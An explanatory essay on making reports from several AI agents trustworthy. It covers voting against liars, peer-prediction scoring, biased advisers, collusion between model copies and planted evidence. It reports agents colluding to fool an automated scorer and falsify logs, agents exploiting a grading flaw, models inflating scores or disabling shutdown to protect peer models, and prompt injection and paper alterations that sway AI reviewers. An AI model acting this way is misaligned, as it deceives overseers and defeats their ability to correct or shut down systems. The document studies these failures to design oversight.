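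Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction to the owner's checks never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the outcome with the highest reward, and can increase it. Their proof covers every scheme they knew of that met their conditions.

Suppose the owner pays an agent 1 whenever its unchecked answer matches another agent's. Agents that all follow the low-effort signal match every time, while honest ones match 68% of the time. The engineer would have to check 56% of the answers before an honest group earned as much as a group following the signal. A single agent would gain by answering honestly while the others followed the signal only once the engineer checked 66%.

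Spot checks work only if some questions can be checked independently and the agents can't guess which ones. The owner can't check the question about the vanished records, but the engineer could check a random 100 of the 1,000 backlogged questions about past changes and reward the agents on those results alone.

### Removing the cheap signal from the score

If the principal knows what the cheap signal is, they can try to take it out of the score. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method for human workers whose job is to label data but who may pass off a language model's answers as their own. The principal has a language model answer the questions too, and then compares only questions to which it gave the same answer. For yes/no questions, a worker's score is in effect

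rate of agreement with a peer on the same question − rate of agreement across different questions

Agents that copy the reference-number cue give matching answers on every question but on only half of randomly chosen pairs of different questions, so without grouping they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest agents score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If the owner compares odd-numbered questions only with one another, copiers give the same answer to all of them and score 1 − 1 = 0, while honest agents still score 0.18. The scores are the same for even-numbered questions.

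This works perfectly only if the principal's version of the signal accounts for all the extra agreement between cheaters. Zhang and colleagues prove that if some correlation is left over, workers can in some cases score higher by blending the signal with their own judgement than by being honest. In tests, they found leftover correlation even when the cheaters and the principal used the same model, because separate runs of the model still agreed more than the method allows for.

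A weaker condition is enough to deter workers who simply copy the model or guess on some questions. After the principal accounts for the known signal, honest workers' answers must be more strongly related to one another than a model's answers are to honest workers' answers or to those from another run of the model. The condition held in tests on offensive comments and on preferences between chatbot answers, provided the principal used the same model as the cheaters.

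Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the workers in the data with simulated cheaters, some of which copied GPT-4. With the adjustment for GPT-4's answers, a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time on the preference data, compared with 70% without it. When workers were scored by accuracy estimates from the Dawid–Skene model instead, the figure was 68%. On hateful comments, the adjustment raised the figure only from 84% to 85%.

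These tests used older models and took human judgement as the standard. If all the sources are AI systems, their careful answers may share little beyond what a cheap model would also say, so the weaker condition could fail.

The owner could still try the method on the backlog by having a small model guess each answer from the wording of the question alone. Comparing only questions with the same guess would remove the reward for agreeing on an answer because it sounds likely. The reward for agreeing on a false note in the project files would remain, unless the owner knew about the note and could group the questions by the note's claim.

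## Sources that lie together or are misled together

A reward can make lying unprofitable for an agent that acts alone, but agents that lie together can often still profit. Suppose the owner of the vanished records suspects that some of the agents have agreed on a false story. A vote can still produce the right answer if few enough of them are lying.

### How many liars a vote can survive

If at most f sources lie and every honest source is right, the principal needs 2f + 1 answers. At least f + 1 of them come from honest sources, so the correct answer wins a majority vote whatever the liars do. Three answers are enough if one source lies, and seven are enough if three lie. With only 2f answers, the liars could force a tie.

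Computer scientists often quote a higher number, 3f + 1, which applies to a harder problem. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all make the same decision, but a traitor can tell one of them to attack and another to retreat.

The same thing could happen to the company's agents. Suppose A has to pass on the owner's instruction about the nightly script to B and C, and one of the three may be a liar. B hears "stop" from A, but C tells B that A said "continue". Either C is misquoting A or A gave them different instructions, and B can't tell which. B ought to obey A if A is honest, and it can't rule that out, so it has to stop the script. For the same reason, C has to do whatever A told it. But if A is the liar, B stops the script while C keeps it running, although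 both are honest.

A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If A is honest and C lies, B still has two accurate reports against one. If A is the liar, the other three are honest and compare the same reports, so they reach the same decision. Larger groups also need more than three times as many agents as liars. If some method let 3f agents reach agreement despite f liars, three agents could each simulate f agents and reach agreement despite one liar, which is impossible.

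An owner who collects every answer directly needs only 2f + 1 agents, because no agent relays another's answer. The higher number matters when agents pass messages along or have to act together while the owner is away. Unforgeable signatures also remove the difficulty, however many traitors there are, because no general can then misquote another.

### When honest sources also make mistakes

A minority of colluding sources can make a majority vote less accurate than a single honest source, because honest sources are sometimes wrong too. Suppose seven sources answer a yes/no question, and three of them know the truth and have agreed to give the false answer. The other four are honest, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are conditionally independent. The majority is correct only if all four honest sources are right, which happens 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, compared with 90% for one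 honest source alone.

| Liars among seven sources | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 91.9% |
| 3 | 65.6% |

The owner can't follow an honest source because they don't know which of the seven are honest. A source picked at random would be right only 51% of the time.

The size of the majority also becomes misleading. With three liars among the seven sources, the correct answer can get at most four votes. About 95% of votes end 4–3, and the majority is right in 69% of those. In a 5–2 vote the majority is always wrong, but an owner who believed that all seven sources were honest and independent would put the odds that it was right at 729 to 1.

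A vote is right more often when the question has many possible answers, provided honest mistakes don't match the liars' answer. One honest mistake then produces a 3–3 tie instead of a wrong result. If the owner breaks ties at random, the vote is right 80% of the time.

Adding sources helps only if liars make up a small enough share of them. In a very large group answering a yes/no question, the truth wins if correct answers from honest sources make up more than half of all the answers. If honest sources have accuracy p, the share of liars therefore has to be below

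1 − 1 ÷ (2p)

That is 44% if honest sources are right 90% of the time, 29% if they are right 70%, and 17% if they are right 60%. A modest share of liars can therefore defeat a large group of mediocre sources.

### Advisers with something to gain

The liars in these examples always give the false answer. A more realistic liar wants a particular decision and tells the truth when it supports that decision. Economists have studied such advisers, who know the facts but whose goals differ somewhat from the principal's.

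In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed advisers who can hide evidence but can't forge it. Suppose agent C has tested the storage move on 100 records and wants the owner to think it is safe. If no records disappeared, C will show the result, so silence means that at least one did. But then C would also show a loss of exactly one record, to keep the owner from assuming a larger loss. The same reasoning applies to two lost records, and so on, until only the worst result is worth hiding. An owner who knows that C has run the test and wants the move to look safe can therefore treat silence as an admission that the test went badly.

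Milgrom and Roberts also showed that opposed advisers can protect a less sophisticated principal. If A wants the owner to blame Y and C wants the owner to blame X, whichever agent the truth favors will produce the evidence. This works only if, for every wrong decision, some adviser prefers the right one and can prove that it is right. If another change, Z, caused the loss and both agents want to hide it, neither will produce evidence about Z.

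Agents often can make claims but not prove them. In 2001 Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts one after the other. Suppose the owner asks two agents how many records disappeared. If both want the owner to overestimate the loss, asking both is no better than asking the less biased one alone. If one wants a high figure and the other a low one, asking both helps. Letting them rebut each other can reveal the exact number, unless their biases are too strong.

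Marco Battaglini found in 2002 that differences in bias can be more useful when the principal has several quantities to decide. Suppose the owner must set separate budgets for repairing the script and the storage system, and both agents know the right amounts. A wants the owner to overspend on storage and C wants the same for the script, but otherwise they share the owner's aims. The owner can ask A only about the script and C only about storage, so neither has a reason to mislead. Battaglini proved that a similar arrangement can reveal the whole truth however strong the biases are, as long as they don't fall along the same line.

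Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed in 2008 that this can fail when the possible answers have limits. Suppose the owner has exactly $10,000 to divide between the two repairs. A says all of it should go to storage, and C says all of it should go to the script, so at least one of them has lied. If C lied, it gains from every dollar spent on the script, and if A lied, it gains from every dollar spent on storage. Any division of the money rewards at least one of these lies, so the owner can't deter both when the biases are strong.

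The question "Did X or Y cause the loss?" has the same limitation. If A wants the owner to blame X whatever happened, and C wants the owner to blame Y, their claims are worthless without evidence.

These results require the principal to know the direction of each source's bias and sometimes roughly how strong it is. They also require that the sources know the truth and make no side deals. People's interests are often public, as when a salesman recommends his own product, but the owner may have no idea whether agent C has an aim of its own, or whether a differently worded prompt would change it. The owner can give agents known, opposed aims by assigning them to opposite sides of a debate, though an agent might not pursue the aim it receives.

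### The dispute over collusion

Researchers disagree about whether highly capable AI systems would act separately at all. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that a principal can make collusion a losing strategy even for superintelligent, self-interested systems. He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, observe one another's choices and interact repeatedly. It is harder among many systems with different training, information and aims, especially if few channels connect them.

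Drexler would have some systems compete to propose answers and others compete to find faults in them. He would also use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier questions, so that no system can later reward another for keeping quiet about a fault. He considers these measures practical because anyone who wants good answers already has reasons to use varied systems and independent critics.

A group of AI systems is more likely to expose a lie if the systems differ from one another. Suppose each of ten systems has a 20% chance of exposing a lie that the others would tell. If they act independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are so alike that they all act the same way, the chance is 80%.

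Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AI systems smart enough to matter would probably collude. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares these plans to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight one another, and can offer treasure to anyone who reports a plot. But the offer works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure themselves.

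They also doubt that monitors can solve the problem. A weak monitor may not understand the tricks of the system it watches, and one capable enough to understand them might betray people itself. And if the systems are helping people build a superintelligence that shares human aims, they have the most reason to collude just before the work succeeds, because success would end their chance of taking control.

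Drexler answers that this picture wrongly treats AI systems as a united group facing humanity. The systems he has in mind do separate, limited jobs, and some look for faults in others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such proposals that a complicated arrangement mostly makes the point of failure harder to see, and that people would have to get it right on the first try.

Drexler's claim is more modest because it requires only that some arrangement work, not that every group of systems stay divided. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument against relying on rewards once the systems can seize them, but it is weaker in the case of the vanished records, where the owner controls the rewards and can recover from a failed attempt. Using varied agents and separating them is worthwhile in that case. But an owner who rewards agents for exposing others must check each accusation, because otherwise a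 liar could collect the reward by accusing an honest agent.

### Copies that need no messages

Separating agents does little to prevent collusion if they can coordinate without communicating. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that two people who can't talk to each other often coordinate by choosing whatever option seems most obvious to both. Two copies of one model are likely to find the same option obvious.

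Suppose an agent gains 1 point if another agent tells the same lie and loses 1 point if their stories conflict, and there are ten plausible lies to choose from. Two unrelated agents that choose at random match 10% of the time, so each loses 0.8 points on average by lying. Two copies of the same agent that choose the same lie 80% of the time each gain 0.6 points on average, even if they never communicate.

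Copies may also be harder to turn against each other. Suppose two agents have told the same lie, and each will earn 2 if both keep quiet. If only one exposes the lie, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both expose it, each earns 1. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed should expose the lie, because it earns more by doing so whatever the other does. But a copy might reason that the other copy will choose as it does. It would then keep quiet, because it earns 2 if both keep quiet and only 1 if both expose the lie. The owner could correct this by raising each agent's reward to more than 2 when both expose the lie.

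The copies can both keep quiet without reasoning about each other, because if training has inclined one to do so, it has inclined the other too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, others are likely to follow. It recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. It also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

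A model may be too lenient towards its own work even without intending to deceive. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated the same actions as safer and more correct when they were led to think they had taken those actions themselves. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a *prompt injection*, which is text planted to make an AI system obey a false instruction. The owner should therefore count copies of a model as one source and hide who did the work when asking one of them to review it.

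### Agents that found one another

Agents may find a way to communicate even when a principal tries to isolate them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents fully separate, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

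Many of the agents had been attempting tasks that turned out to be impossible. They worked together to fool the program that scored them, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified material, though every case they saw was small.

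The incident is strong evidence that a principal has to test whether isolation works. It is weaker evidence that agents would agree on a lie to tell a person. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since their main target was the automatic scorer. One internal OpenAI model also accounted for most of the activity, so the incident does not show whether agents from different companies would have cooperated as readily.

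The investigation itself ran into the problem of using AI systems to check one another. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, a reader quotes a footnote about one case. An AI analyst described an agent's deceptive code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have *overstated* how worrying the behaviour was.

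The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst had intentionally played down the deception. But someone who relied on both reports would have formed too mild a view of what had happened, and the second report would have made that view look better supported. Other commenters criticised the investigation's narrow scope, which covered only about a week of activity, and OpenAI's right to redact non-public information.

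### Agents that exposed one another

A Google DeepMind study gives some support to Drexler's hope that a few systems will refuse to go along with the others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and a way to exploit it spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Although 14% of the agents cheated, about a quarter began to audit the work, boycott it or file complaints.

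Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that nobody outside the group prompted either the cheating or the whistleblowing. The agents had a tool for reporting grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it. A principal who wants agents to expose one another has to read their reports.

The study also shows why the number of agents matters. If 25 of the 100 agents were willing to object, a random group of three would include no objector 42% of the time, and a group of ten 5% of the time. The chance of having no objector may be higher when agents work separately, because some of the 25 may have objected only after seeing others do so. All the agents ran on the same model, but only some objected, which suggests that copies of a model don't always act alike, at least once they have had different experiences.

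Reading agents' messages is not always enough to detect collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of language-model agents, measures how far a group's actions depart from the goal the agents are supposed to share. This separates real collusion from "collusion on paper", in which agents make a plan but don't carry it out. It can also catch agents that collude without a prompt telling them to. But the auditor has to know what the agents would have done if they had pursued the shared goal, and so can't measure a departure from the right answer when that answer is unknown.

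### Judges that protect other systems

Several experiments suggest that an AI judge may change its verdict to protect the system it is judging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had told them to.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes tests in which one model had to evaluate another's work or manage its files, and doing so faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Some models inflated a weak model's score to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would cause a shutdown and argued that the other model deserved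 an appeal.

Dawn Song, who led the new study, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models behaved as they did. The models might have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data or overextending a rule against causing harm. Earlier research by Google DeepMind had found that models rarely schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was, but Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

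*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, supports the original study's main finding but makes loyalty between machines a less likely explanation. It found no significant difference, across the models it tested, between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal. The models may simply be reluctant to cause someone's removal.

The effect on the owner could be the same either way. If D has information that a bad verdict will lead the owner to shut down A, D may defend A's answer even when it is wrong. The models in the experiment got information about the consequences from documents they could read while working. The owner should therefore keep such information out of D's files and instructions, and remove the agents' names from the answers.

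### Honest agents with planted evidence

An attacker can mislead the agents by corrupting what they read, which may be easier than corrupting the agents themselves. Someone who wanted to hide a fault in the storage system could have planted the false note about change X in the project files. Agents that believe the note have not lied or coordinated, so rewarding honesty would not help, and questioning them separately would produce consistent accounts.

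In a vote, an honest source that believes the note does the same damage as a liar. If three of seven sources believe the note, and the other four are each right 90% of the time, the vote is right only 66% of the time, as it was with three liars. If all seven believe the note, the vote is always wrong.

Even a small chance of planted evidence limits what unanimity can prove. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has planted a note that fools every source, and that otherwise the sources are independent and 90% accurate. On a yes/no question, a unanimous answer would be right about 90% of the time with seven sources, but only about 70% of the time with twenty. Similarly, ten matching answers were weaker evidence than three when the sources sometimes repeated one another.

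Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered scientific papers so that AI reviewers would rate them more highly. Altering a ten-page conference paper took about five minutes and cost about $1, and the changes were hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. The inflated reviews could shift an editor's recommendation from rejection towards acceptance. If the editor asked for more AI reviews of the same altered paper, those could all be inflated in the same way.

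A document can also mislead many agents unintentionally. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had read a research paper describing the cybersecurity test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days trying to get around this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included. By sharing information, the agents spread the false belief instead of correcting it.

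Lamport and colleagues saw the same weakness in ordinary computer systems. Their method can ensure that every working processor uses the same input, but it can't make a faulty input correct. For a missile-defence system, they therefore recommended several radars as well as several computers. The owner likewise needs several agents and separate kinds of evidence for them to interpret, such as a backup, a payment provider's records and customers' confirmation emails. If one agent sees only the emails and another only the payment records, a false note in the project files can't mislead either.

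The owner can also look for the document an answer depends on. If there is a record of which files an agent used, the owner can have a fresh copy of the agent answer again without one of them. If A names X with the note and Y without it, the owner knows that A's answer depends on the note. The engineer can then check details such as who wrote the note, when they added it and whether the script really deletes live records. The note may still be true, because removing a true and important document would also change the answer.

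This test can miss planted evidence if the same false claim appears in several files. Removing only one of them may leave A's answer unchanged, which makes the answer look well supported. The owner should group files that repeat the same claim and remove the whole group at once. If someone has altered every relevant file, the agents have no true evidence to find, and the owner needs a record that this person couldn't reach.
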